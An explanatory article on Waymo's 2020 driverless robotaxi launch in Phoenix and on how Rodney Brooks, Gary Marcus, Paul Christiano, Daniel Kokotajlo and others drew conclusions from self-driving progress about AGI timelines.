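# Gary Marcus, Rodney Brooks and the use of Waymo's Phoenix launch as evidence on AI timelines

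## What Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020

On 8 October 2020 Waymo, the self-driving car company of Google's parent Alphabet, opened a robotaxi service to the general public in part of suburban Phoenix, Arizona. Robotaxis carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. People have used the launch, and services like it, as evidence about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole. Researchers disagree about when a machine will match people across most cognitive tasks. They call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasts of when AGI or something similarly powerful will arrive are called AI timelines.

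The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the slow spread of robotaxis as a sign that machine learning (software that learns skills from examples rather than from hand-written rules) handles rare situations badly, and that AGI is therefore far off. Others replied that driving is an unusual task and a poor guide to other tasks. Writers also disagree about whether AGI must be able to act in the physical world, so a system that could draft contracts and prove theorems but not drive would count as AGI for only some of them. None of them would count a perfect robotaxi as AGI, since it can only drive.

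### What a rider could hail

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Since December 2018 it had run an app-based ride service called Waymo One in the Phoenix suburbs, mostly with a safety driver, an employee in the car who can take over. Until October 2020, only a few hundred "early riders", who had signed non-disclosure agreements, had travelled without a safety driver. Waymo (2020) announced that existing Waymo One members could now do so too, bring friends and family, and talk freely about their rides. New customers would be able to join through the app over the following weeks.

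At first every ride would be driverless, partly because of the pandemic. Waymo wanted barriers between the front row and the passenger cabin before it put employees and customers in the same van again. It planned to bring safety drivers back later in the year to add capacity and serve a larger area.

Before the pandemic, Waymo One covered roughly 100 square miles, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), but the driverless vans would keep to about 50, slightly more than the area of San Francisco. This smaller area included parts of Chandler, Mesa and Tempe, the three suburbs listed in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The vans, Chrysler Pacifica hybrids, ran day and night, but only on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, which excluded freeways. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel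 and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Waymo employees, adds that the vans did not run driverless in bad weather such as heavy rain and dust storms.

Limits like these are part of the definition of a Level 4 system, which is what Waymo was building. SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road constantly. A Level 4 car needs no human driver as long as it stays within stated limits of place and weather. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, gives "local driverless taxi" as its example. Level 5 has no such limits, so a Level 5 car would have to cope with snow piling up on its laser sensors and with country roads that have no painted lines, two of the obstacles listed by The Robot Report, a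 trade publication.

The robotaxi operated only within a geofence, a mapped boundary. A passenger in Chandler could ride to the covered part of Tempe but not on to downtown Phoenix.

Waymo chose to aim for Level 4. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith et al., 2020) explains that early tests of systems that relied on a human for safety had convinced the company to build one that did not. Chief executive John Krafcik had told CNN (2018) that Level 5 was impossible and "a somewhat unreasonable expectation", given how rarely anyone needs to drive from San Francisco to Santiago in Chile. Having a geofence in Phoenix was therefore not a failure by Waymo's own standard, though the size of the geofence is a separate question.

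### Who helped the car

A safety driver watches while the software steers and plans the route, and takes over when it makes a mistake or drives too cautiously. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the van starts to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk. The safety driver judges that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and continues at the original speed.

With that person gone, the cars still had remote assistance, in which someone outside the car responds to its queries or suggests a path when its software has low confidence. In an example from Phoenix New Times' *Drivers Needed* (2018), if all the traffic lights at an intersection are dark, the van may contact the control center to check whether to treat it as a four-way stop. It may also call about a stalled car in the middle of the road.

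The remote staff could not drive the van. The Associated Press' *Waymo removing backup drivers from its autonomous vehicles* (2020) reported that nobody watching from afar could take over in an emergency, and Webb and colleagues likewise wrote that staff supply information and direction while the software does all of the driving. Waymo has kept to this account, most recently in *Advice, not control* (2026). Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, still refused to count the service as driverless while remote staff stood by.

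Helpers are there largely for edge cases, situations that a system has seldom or never met in training. Waymo's engineers also use the term more narrowly, for a test scenario in which one condition is at an extreme value. A reporter from Phoenix New Times saw something like an edge case in late 2016, when a Waymo vehicle would not pass a slow-moving street sweeper. Engineers can fix a single problem like this, but the long tail is harder to deal with because it contains a very large number of edge cases, each rare but together common enough to matter.

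Removing the safety driver was a much bigger step than it appears, because a car can meet odd situations often even if each kind is rare. As an invented example, suppose that ten thousand kinds of odd situation exist and that each turns up once in a million miles. A car will then meet one every hundred miles on average, and fixing any single kind will hardly change that figure. A safety driver can handle these situations without the passengers noticing, but when the front seat is empty, no employee is there to do so.

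### About a hundred rides a week

Waymo said in its announcement that 5 to 10% of its 2020 rides had been driverless, but did not give the total. Schwall and colleagues report that the company was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week by early 2020. That works out to between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week before the pandemic cut demand.

The reported goal for the public service was about the same. Input, a technology magazine, wrote that Waymo expected to provide 100 driverless rides a week by the end of the year, and Brooks repeated the number. If that is right, Waymo was opening the service to everyone while planning to provide no more rides than it had already given a few hundred hand-picked customers. Bloomberg counted more than 300 vans in the fleet, so the target would be about one ride a week for every three vans.

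There is some reason to doubt the figure, since Input's article also turned the 50-square-mile service area into a "50-mile radius", an area more than a hundred times as large. Waymo's spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, also gave a very different impression in The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020), where she cited the old total of 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides and expected the company to "reach and exceed that volume". Both statements could be true if rides with safety drivers were to account for most of the recovery in volume. By the following July, Tech Brew (2021) reported, the service was giving hundreds of rides a week, still within 50 square miles. Waymo did therefore pass 100, though perhaps not by the stated date, but it was a very small taxi company either way.

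Waymo had also driven few miles without a driver, covering 65,000 around Phoenix between January 2019 and September 2020, compared with 6.1 million with safety drivers in 2019 alone. Schwall and colleagues report one collision in driverless mode over that period. Across both modes they count 47 contacts of any kind, and they would expect none of them to cause severe injury. Of the 47, 29 happened only in simulations of what the van would have done if the safety driver had not stepped in. This record is encouraging for the supervised system, but 65,000 miles is far too little to measure how often the driverless service would have serious crashes, since human drivers go much further than that between them.

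### What Waymo had promised

Waymo's statements in 2017 gave reason to expect a larger service, and sooner. In November of that year Waymo (2017) announced that some of its vans were driving in the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat, that members of the public would take trips in them "over the next few months", and that the area would eventually grow larger than Greater London. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put the eventual area at about 600 square miles. The 2020 service covered a twelfth of that. Waymo had set no date for reaching that size, so the clear miss was the timing of general access, which took nearly three years.

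Korosec also reported that about 100 vans were already driving around Chandler without a test driver. That is hard to reconcile with Krafcik's statement to reporters on the eve of the 2020 launch that Waymo had needed two years before even three cars could run driverless in Phoenix at once, and another year to reach a hundred. In its own 2017 post, Waymo had mentioned only "a subset of our fleet".

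The promises for 2018 were firmer. In March 2018, Krafcik expected to start a driverless ride service for the public by the end of the year. Waymo told Phoenix New Times the same, and said a full-scale program would follow in 2020, with a fleet able to give up to a million rides a day. Waymo's 2,000 rides a week came to fewer than 300 a day, nearly all with a safety driver.

Waymo launched Waymo One in December 2018, saying that its own trained drivers would supervise the vehicles "at first" (Waymo, 2018). The customers were several hundred people who had already been riding in the test program. Axios' *With baby steps, Waymo launches first self-driving taxi service* (2018) cited analysts who expected about 100 of the company's 600 vans to be available for hire. Waymo had by then offered some early riders trips with no driver, so it had partly kept its 2017 promise. But it conceded to Phoenix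 New Times that a fully driverless ride-hailing system was still a long way off.

Krafcik had become more cautious a few weeks earlier. In Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018), he called the technology "really, really hard" and said that driverless cars would always have constraints. The people who knew the system best had misjudged by about two years how soon they could take the employee out of the car, even in a place they had picked themselves. Their error counts against trusting developers' dates, but it does not by itself show whether the remaining work would take three years or thirty.

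### Krafcik and Musk

Krafcik told reporters that the launch was "a really, really big deal, we think, for us, and for the world." He also worried about whether Waymo had enough vehicles to meet demand. Jalopnik's *Driverless Waymo Rides Are Opening To The Public* (2020) reported his remark that a few weeks of purely driverless operation would give the company clues about when it could "open up the tap".

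Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was less enthusiastic. "Waymo is impressive, but a highly specialized solution," he wrote on Twitter that day, and he called Tesla's own approach a general one. Shahan (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Updates & Notes from Elon Musk*, reproduces the exchange that followed. Waymo's account replied to Musk's first tweet that it did specialize, in "zero intervention driving". When someone asked what was so specialized about Waymo, another commenter answered that its cars worked only where they had high-resolution maps, and only while the roads still matched them. Musk agreed. He wrote that Tesla had tried that approach for too long and that it "gives a false sense of victory being close". He called it a "tantalizing local maximum", a mathematical term for a peak that is higher than everything near it but not the highest overall, so that reaching a higher one means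 first going back down.

Musk was selling a rival product, which is a reason to be cautious about his remarks. They are still useful because he was clearly not a sceptic about AI. In April 2019 he had said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, a forecast that Brooks mocked at the time. Yet he complained that Waymo had fitted a system to one well-mapped place and that the real world is "too messy & weird" for this to carry over, which is close to what critics of AI were saying about machine learning in general. Unlike them, he thought a better learning system would fix the problem, and he expected that within weeks one would drive on roads that were new to it.

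The complaint had some merit because Phoenix is an easy place to start. The climate is dry and, in 2020, Arizona had few rules for driverless cars. Input guessed that a dense city with changeable weather, such as Boston, might have to wait another few years, and The Robot Report thought the snowy Northeast would be much harder. An optimist could conclude from the 50 square miles that the basic problem was solved and that expanding would take only mapping, testing and money, city by city. A skeptic could conclude that everywhere else would be worse, since those 50 square miles had taken years and billions of dollars even in good weather and below 45 mph.

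## The critics' case: hidden helpers, easy streets and endless edge cases

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks gave his verdict on the new service on 1 January 2021, twelve weeks after it opened: "No, not, no." On 1 January 2018 he had published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. One was that no driverless taxi service would start in a major US city before 2022, even one with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day. He had a stake in the verdict because counting Waymo's service might have made that forecast wrong.

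His main objection was to the remote staff. A press story had called the taxis fully driverless but mentioned further down that they still had "remote overseers". Waymo would not tell reporters whether each overseer watched more than one car, so as far as outsiders knew, every car could have had its own full-time remote employee. Waymo says its staff only advise while the software drives, but that does not establish how many advisers there are or how often they step in.

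Brooks's standard had shifted a little, however. In January 2019 he required that no human be driving the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", and by Waymo's account nobody operated the vans remotely. That May, *AGI Has Been Delayed* set three tests for an autonomous taxi: it has no safety driver, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and it shares ordinary streets with human drivers. The Phoenix service passed all three. The same post also said that customers must be able to go anywhere a normal taxi would take them, which no geofenced service can offer. His "no" therefore depends on counting an adviser as a driver, or on holding that a geofenced service is not a taxi. Both positions are defensible, but a reader who had taken the three tests at face value would have expected a yes.

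He also complained that companies chose "the most benign public suburbs imaginable", where a car can safely make a sudden emergency stop. A car that can stop at any time has a safe response to most odd situations, including ones its engineers never thought of. On a freeway, stopping is itself dangerous. Waymo said its driverless rides took place on "high-speed roads", but the speed limit on those roads was at most 45 mph.

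The Economist had made a similar complaint a year before the launch, in an article the Star Tribune reprinted as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). It called Phoenix's wide, sunny streets some of the easiest in the world to drive on. Most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours and can then adapt, with some effort, to rush-hour traffic in Bangkok. Waymo's cars had practiced for more than 10 million miles and still had safety drivers in Phoenix. The article concluded more broadly that humanlike general intelligence in a machine "remains distant".

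Brooks's last objection was to the scale, about 100 rides a week. He wrote that services like this would lose money even if they charged a thousand times the usual fare. He gave no costs, so this is better read as exasperation than as an estimate. He was exasperated mostly with journalists, since he called the deployments themselves sensible and necessary steps. In December 2020 a headline had announced "fully driverless" tests in San Francisco by Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors. The story below it revealed that each car had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it, and another watching remotely. Brooks told reporters to ask any such company:

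- Is there an employee in the car, and can that person stop it or take over?
- Can anyone outside monitor the car, order it to stop, or set a waypoint to free it when it is stuck? How many cars does that person watch now, as opposed to in the company's plans?
- Does a second car follow behind to prevent rear-end collisions, and can anyone in it stop the first?
- Does the service run at all hours and in really bad weather?
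- What area does it cover, and which streets inside that area does it avoid?
- Can passengers get in and out anywhere, even three meters further on, or only at set points?
- Can they change the destination or end the ride early?
- Can they talk to the car itself, and not just to a remote worker?

For Waymo, the answers about staff in the car, hours, weather and area were already public. The important question was how many cars each remote worker watched, and Waymo had not answered it. The final questions are about whether the service is a good taxi, not whether it is driverless. When a reader objected to the question about voice, Brooks agreed that self-driving does not require it.

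Complaints about the helpers continued after the launch year. The journalist Ira Boudway hailed a driverless Waymo in the same suburbs over the following winter's holidays. The headline of his account, *My ride in a fully driverless car still required two humans* (Boudway, 2022), is a complaint Brooks could have made.

### Marcus on learning from examples

Marcus appears not to have published any comment on the October 2020 launch. His recorded arguments about driverless cars come from other years, mainly 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they start from how machine learning works rather than from what any company had deployed.

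A system trained on examples does well in new situations to the extent that they resemble those examples. Marcus (2016) said in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, an interview with the website Edge, that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto, California, but much less sure in snow, in rain or with anything they had not seen before. He cited a report that the great triumph of late 2015 at Google's car project was getting the cars to recognize leaves. In *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he described the same limit as the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. A car interpolates when it changes lanes in surroundings like those in its training data. It has to extrapolate when freak snow in Vancouver hides the road, and he thought that current systems could not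 do this.

The critics also argue that cars keep encountering situations unlike the old ones. Marcus's example in 2016 was a parade. A driver who has hardly ever seen one can still reason that there are a lot of people about and that it would be best to stop and wait. A car might manage this too, or the crowd might not match anything it has learned about individual pedestrians. Drivers also behave differently in New York than in Palo Alto. Driving leaves little room for error. People don't much mind if software recommends one bad book out of four, but a car has to be right almost every time.

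Everyday driving supplies plenty of examples and rare situations supply few, so more data helps least with the rare situations, where the car needs it most. In his May 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus argued that this misleads people about how close they are, because the common cases come first and easily. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla summoned by its owner with nobody driving had hit a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. In August 2023, days after California regulators let Cruise and Waymo expand across San Francisco, a driverless car there got stuck in wet concrete. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Marcus quoted his 2016 interview at length, said that nearly every word still applied, and concluded that however much data the cars get, "there's always something new".

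Whether that is true in practice depends on the shape of the long tail, which Marcus assumes but does not measure. In the invented example above, there are ten thousand kinds of odd situation, and each turns up once in a million miles. A fleet that drove five million miles would meet more than 99% of them at least once. If one meeting were enough to learn from, the fleet would soon have the data to handle them all. But suppose there are also a hundred thousand kinds that each turn up once in ten million miles, and a million that each turn up once in a hundred million. Each group would then produce one odd situation every hundred miles on average, but learning to handle each group would take ten times as much driving as the one before. In that case, Marcus would be right in practice.

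Experts disagreed about whether driving data could cover every edge case. In 2019 a reader of Brooks quoted two opposing tweets in the comments. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that the data from Tesla's half a million cars "should be enough to cover every possible case". François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, replied that "the long tail is fat", in effect saying that no realistic amount of data would be enough.

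In 2016 Marcus thought the problem would be solved eventually, in ten years or perhaps fifty, and in his letter to Musk he denied that outliers (his usual word for edge cases) were "literally unsolvable". He wanted researchers to combine learning from data with explicit rules and reasoning. He told Carroll that nobody knew how to put the California driver's code into a deep learning system (one built from many-layered artificial neural networks) and make it follow the rules.

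In August 2023 he conceded that snow and rain were no longer quite the problem they had been, which is awkward for his argument. They had been his leading examples of conditions that defeat the cars, and by his own account the cars still relied too much on data and too little on reasoning. So at least some of what looked like the long tail in 2016 had shrunk without the change of method he was asking for. The wet concrete incident shows that other edge cases remained, but not how many.

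### Three kinds of car

In the same essay Marcus also used Brooks's point about helpers to argue that there were no truly self-driving cars yet, because every one on public roads had a safety driver or someone watching remotely. About ten cars had just stalled on a busy San Francisco street after losing contact with their control center, which is fairly direct evidence that they depended on it.

Marcus went further in November 2023, after Cruise disclosed how often its cars called for help. In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, he divided the field into self-driving, driver-assist and remotely assisted driving. He considered the last "basically just driver assist" with the assistant outside the car. He suspected that nearly all published results came from cars with human help, either in the car or remote. He knew of no one who had ever released clean data on driving without remote help, since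 regulators had not asked for it. He wrote that Waymo was probably better than Cruise, but how much better was "anybody's guess".

This is a good reason not to treat a robotaxi's record as a measure of what its software can do alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt the safety figures, though Marcus thought it undermined those too. Other people on the road encounter the car and its helpers together, so their combined crash record is the one that matters to them. Marcus's three categories also leave out what Waymo was aiming for, a Level 4 car that never calls for help inside its geofence. Such a car would not be remotely assisted, but it would not fit his category of true self-driving either, because he equated that with Level 5.

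### What a hundred rides a week can reveal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi has trouble handling one event in every 1,000 miles and that the average ride is 5 miles long. That would be about one such event in every 200 rides, so a larger launch would run into more of them.

| Rides a week | Miles a week | Puzzling events | An event that occurs once in a million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
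| 100 | 500 | one every two weeks | about once in 38 years |
| 500,000 | 2.5 million | 2,500 a week | two or three times a week |

At 100 rides a week, a remote worker could deal with each puzzle at leisure, and most customers would never see one. At 500,000 rides a week, the same software would produce about 15 puzzles an hour, day and night, which a modest call center could handle. If each car needed help every 10 miles instead, there would be about 1,500 calls an hour, and the ratio of staff to cars, which Brooks asked about, would determine whether the business was viable.

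A small service running smoothly is therefore weak evidence against Marcus. In its 65,000 driverless miles before the launch, Waymo had about a one in sixteen chance of meeting any particular once-in-a-million-miles event. Waymo's engineers had more evidence than the public, because they could also learn from millions of miles driven with safety drivers. The launch's small scale was not evidence for an endless supply of edge cases either, since a company can start small out of caution or for lack of vehicles.

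Single rides reveal even less. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, had a perfect demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 in one of the cars that became Waymo's. He thought the technology was very close, but "then it still took a long time", he recalls in a passage quoted in strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. He attributes the delay to the gap between a demonstration and a product, which is widest where failure has serious consequences. Brooks, by contrast, had a frightening ride after many others. He writes in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (2023) that he was riding in Cruise cars more than once a week, often without incident, until on one ride he thought for half a second that he was about to be in a very bad accident.

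### From driving to AGI

This bears on AGI only with a further premise that links driving to general intelligence. Brooks and Marcus each supplied a quite different one.

Brooks made his argument in May 2019, more than a year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public:

1. An AGI could do whatever people can learn to do, and people can learn to drive.
2. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere, at Level 5, are 30 to 50 years away.
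3. So AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away.

Brooks told one reader that this had the form "A is strictly a superset of B". He was not claiming that a car needs AGI to drive, and he was unsure whether Level 5 would require it. He called driving "a very low bound" on AGI, meaning that AGI would probably take much longer. His own date was 2300, which he said he picked to show how inane it was to predict dates at all.

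The first premise, that an AGI could drive, depends on how AGI is defined. When a reader suggested that an AGI might be unable to drive, Brooks answered that it would then be less general than a person and so not AGI. Some forecasters' definitions support him. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, count only AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which includes driving. Anyone who would call a system AGI even if it could only read, write and reason would reject the premise, and the argument with it.

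The argument's dates come from its second premise, which relies on a remark by Chris Urmson, who once led Google's car project. Brooks found it in an article that said Urmson expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Another reader then posted a fuller version, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a phase-in over the next 30 to 50. Brooks insisted that Urmson clearly meant Level 5, but the quoted words do not mention it and read more naturally as a forecast of how long it will take to replace the world's cars. That could take decades even if someone perfected the software tomorrow, so on this reading the remark does not set an earliest date for AGI.

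Another problem is that Brooks uses one forecast to correct another. If AGI must be able to drive, someone confident of AGI by 2035 should conclude that Urmson is too pessimistic about cars. Brooks's first premise shows that the two forecasts conflict, but a reader still has to decide which to trust. Brooks trusted Urmson because Urmson had spent ten years building the cars. That is reasonable, but the experience does not make him an authority on AGI.

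The Phoenix launch barely bears on this argument. Brooks's bound is driving anywhere on unmodified roads, and he expected driverless cars to come sooner where governments changed the roads to suit them. In 2023 he complained that people had stopped discussing such changes because of a dozen years of promises about cars that wouldn't need them. A van inside a geofence, or a car guided by equipment in the road, could succeed completely without reaching his bound.

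Marcus's argument, from November 2023, runs differently:

1. After more than $100 billion of investment and a huge amount of data, cars still cannot drive reliably without human help.
2. What holds them back is that current methods cope badly with rare situations, and AGI would have to cope with those as well.
3. So AGI is unlikely to come soon.

The first and third steps are in the post. The second comes from Marcus's letter to Musk, who had just forecast AGI by 2029. Marcus wrote that outliers alone might be enough to prevent that. He defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Because this definition includes reliability, a system that has trouble with edge cases may fall short of it. He added that a robot able to work in any home would be far harder to build than a driverless car, because engineers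 build roads in much the same way from town to town.

Marcus cannot rely on Brooks's first premise. In the letter, he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks he thought AI would not manage in 2029: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of them, and only the cooking needs a body, so by Marcus's own rules a system could qualify as AGI without being able to drive. His conclusion depends on the second premise, that the weakness seen in self-driving cars is general. If rare situations are hard for cars because of something peculiar to driving, as the optimists reply, then the $100 billion is evidence of little beyond the difficulty of driving.

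Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach a stronger conclusion than either of them. They list ten things that must all happen for AGI to do most human work by 2043, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%. One of the ten is cheap, capable robots, which they give a 60% chance. Treating the robots as certain raises the total only to about 0.7%, so their pessimism does not depend much on the physical world. In the paper, Allyn-Feuer also counts among his successes a 2016 forecast that the long tail would keep Level 4 cars from being at or near commercial use by 2021. That success is debatable, because Waymo's vans in Phoenix were taking paying passengers by then.

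The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used self-driving cars more cautiously. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) begins with failed forecasts for 2020, including a newspaper's promise that its readers would become permanent backseat drivers and a prediction of 10 million self-driving cars. It does not discuss Waymo or Phoenix. Mitchell uses the forecasts to illustrate a cycle of overconfidence and disappointment. Another researcher, Drew McDermott, had warned of this cycle in 1984, when he imagined funding for AI collapsing "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". Like Marcus, Mitchell thinks that deep learning is brittle, because it can learn statistical patterns that give the right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons and then fail elsewhere. But she sets no date for AGI, and two of the fallacies she describes make it harder to infer one from driving. The first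 is to treat every advance on a narrow task as a step along a single path to general intelligence. If that is a mistake, slow progress on one narrow task is also doubtful evidence of how far away AGI is. The second is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Seeing and moving through a crowded street may be among the hardest things to automate, while tasks that people find far more difficult are easier.

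## The optimists' case: driving is a poor guide to general AI

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, lost about a dozen bets on self-driving cars. He had bet at even odds in 2016 that people would be able to hail one in ten US cities by then. He thought Phoenix was the first place that might qualify, and only from 2022. In a post about the bets, he concluded that the slow progress of self-driving cars should change people's AI timelines only a little.

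In April 2016, after 10 to 20 hours of research, he had put the chance of ten cities at 60%. By 2018 he was below 50%. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40% would have been right on the evidence he had in 2016, and 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He disagreed that everyone had been wildly optimistic, since most people he spoke to thought even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Investors had put in a lot of money, but a modest chance of success could justify that.

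His small update is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has 50% trust in an optimistic forecasting method and 50% in a skeptical one. If the ten cities had a 60% chance under the optimistic method and a 10% chance under the skeptical one, the failure was 40% likely under the optimistic method and 90% likely under the skeptical one. Trust in the optimistic method should therefore fall from 50% to about 31%. Losing a dozen bets does not multiply the effect, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

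Christiano still gave a 30% chance to "transformative AI" by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He noted that people working on self-driving cars had thought 30% by 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low. The AGI researchers may have been more optimistic because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, though the car engineers had also chosen their field and were still skeptical.

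### Hard to do and dangerous to get wrong

Christiano gave two main reasons why driving might be a special case. The first was that driving could be at least as hard for a machine as being a scientist or an engineer, because evolution has made people so good at seeing and reacting quickly. This is Mitchell's point that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, which is known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The idea was common well before 2016, so Christiano did not invent it to excuse his losses.

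The second was that few jobs depend so heavily on never failing. Most minutes of driving are easy, and it matters most to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. A software engineer, by contrast, can write tests, think a change over and check it before anyone relies on it.

He did concede that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than he had guessed from outside the field, and he expected to see such gaps throughout machine learning. This is a large part of Marcus's argument too, but they differ over how long the gap takes to close and how many jobs require closing it completely. One commenter on the post wrote that such gaps arise when engineers solve what everyone took to be the main obstacle and then find many smaller ones behind it. The commenter expected AI to spread as a supervised assistant long before it could replace workers.

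### Kokotajlo's race between AGI and robotaxis

A month later Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, argued that AGI might arrive before robotaxis did. He defined AGI as a program that could replace any human remote worker and do better than the best people at every important task such workers do. Such a program would not have to drive, so Brooks's first premise does not apply to it. By robotaxis he meant at least a million fairly normal taxi rides a day with no one watching and ready to take over, a much larger service than the one Waymo launched in Phoenix in 2020.

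Kokotajlo first argued that hardware limits self-driving cars more than it limits language models. Developers had improved language models largely by making them bigger, and a data center can always add more chips, but a car has to carry and power its own computer. The chip in a Tesla drew about 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, which is about 0.7% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer ten times as large would use about 6.5% of the battery and add tens of thousands of dollars to the price, and one a hundred times as large would use about 65%. He compared the existing network to an ant's brain and pointed out that ants often bump into things.

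These figures are for a family car. A robotaxi can earn money all day, and Cruise's reportedly cost $150,000 or more each, so its owner could afford a better computer than a Tesla buyer could. But the computer's power would still be limited, and it would still have to react within a fraction of a second, which rules out very slow models however cheap chips become.

His second argument was that mistakes are more serious in driving than in office work. An office worker who makes a typo in some code or sends an odd message can fix it or apologize. If cars and people were indestructible, as in a video game, he thought we would probably have robotaxis already, and crashes would just make trips a bit longer. Conversely, if companies had to shut down any chatbot that insulted more than ten users, no chatbots would be left. He added that taxi fleets face more regulatory obstacles than new AI models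 do.

The best objection he could think of was that a remote worker needs far more skills than a driver, so at least a few of those skills are probably harder than driving. He replied that AI might first automate AI research, since no part of it seemed to him harder than driving safely. The automated researchers could then work on the remaining skills. One commenter pointed out that such an AGI could also design a robotaxi and send the plans to a factory. If so, robotaxis could not be much harder to achieve than AGI, though building and approving a million of them would still take time.

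Kokotajlo had written the post in an hour, and readers disliked it and, for a while, changed his mind. He had thought robotaxis were growing slowly, but one reader showed him data in which the total distance driven by Cruise's cars was growing about tenfold a year. He then expected a million rides a day sometime in 2025 and wrote that robotaxis were easier than he had thought. Another reader extended the trend to nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027; Americans drive about three trillion a year. Later, a press report on how often Cruise's staff had to help its cars persuaded Kokotajlo that he had been right the first time. Data from one company with a few hundred cars was too little to support either change of mind.

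### Different software

Other optimists argued that cars tell us little about today's AI because they use an older kind of software. A large language model is one big network trained on an enormous amount of data. Car companies had typically combined many specialized modules, such as one to spot pedestrians and another to plan a path, with hand-written rules for special cases. They had a good reason, since handing a car over to a single network whose workings nobody can inspect is frightening. On this view, slow progress in cars was evidence against the older approach. One supporter had bet that cars would reach human level once companies switched to training a single network from end to end.

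Differences in sensors make comparisons even harder. Waymo's cars measure distances with lasers, which makes their task easier than a human driver's. Older Teslas had a harder task because their cameras had only 1.2 megapixels, which is like driving with bad eyesight and no glasses. When such a car fails, the cause may be its cameras rather than the network that processes their images.

As a reply pointed out, this argument was already less true of Tesla than of the industry in general, because one large network had taken over most of its cars' vision, leaving mainly path planning to smaller modules. And if a car's failures are weak evidence about large models because its software is specialized, then its successes are too, so optimists cannot cite a good year for Waymo as a sign that AGI is near.

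### Bouchard and Karpathy reply

In December 2023 Yarrow Bouchard expressed the skeptical intuition by asking whether, if AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, we should expect AI to have mastered driving already. Driving seemed narrow enough to need much less reasoning than AGI, yet no company had reached Level 5. Bouchard expected AI to master driving fairly early in its progress from video games to everything else, and asked readers why this might be wrong.

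One answer was that twelve years is a long time in AI. In December 2011, twelve years before the question, hardly anyone in the field worked on neural networks, and software could not reliably identify what was in a photograph. A new branch of AI could develop between 2023 and 2035, so an ability that AI lacked in 2023 was weak evidence about what it could do in 2035. This is a good reason not to rule out AGI by 2035, but it doesn't show that we should expect it.

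Bouchard's question also assumes that driving is a narrow task, which readers of Kokotajlo's post had disagreed about. People drive many millions of miles between fatal accidents, and some of the odd situations that come up over that distance might take general intelligence to handle. But a robotaxi could fail in some situations that a person would handle and still be safer overall, because people mostly crash through inattention and ordinary misjudgment.

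Karpathy objected to the optimists' claim that most work is more forgiving than driving. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that improving Tesla's system had been "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He said his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla and that there were more to go.

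Karpathy thought serious software was similar to driving, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. He exempted casual programs, where a bug does little harm. Patel suggested that if a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, a coding agent held to the same standard would have to do seven years' worth of work without one. Because the agent would write code much faster than a person, it would finish that work, and reach its first mistake, much sooner. Karpathy called software "a much harder problem" in some ways, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

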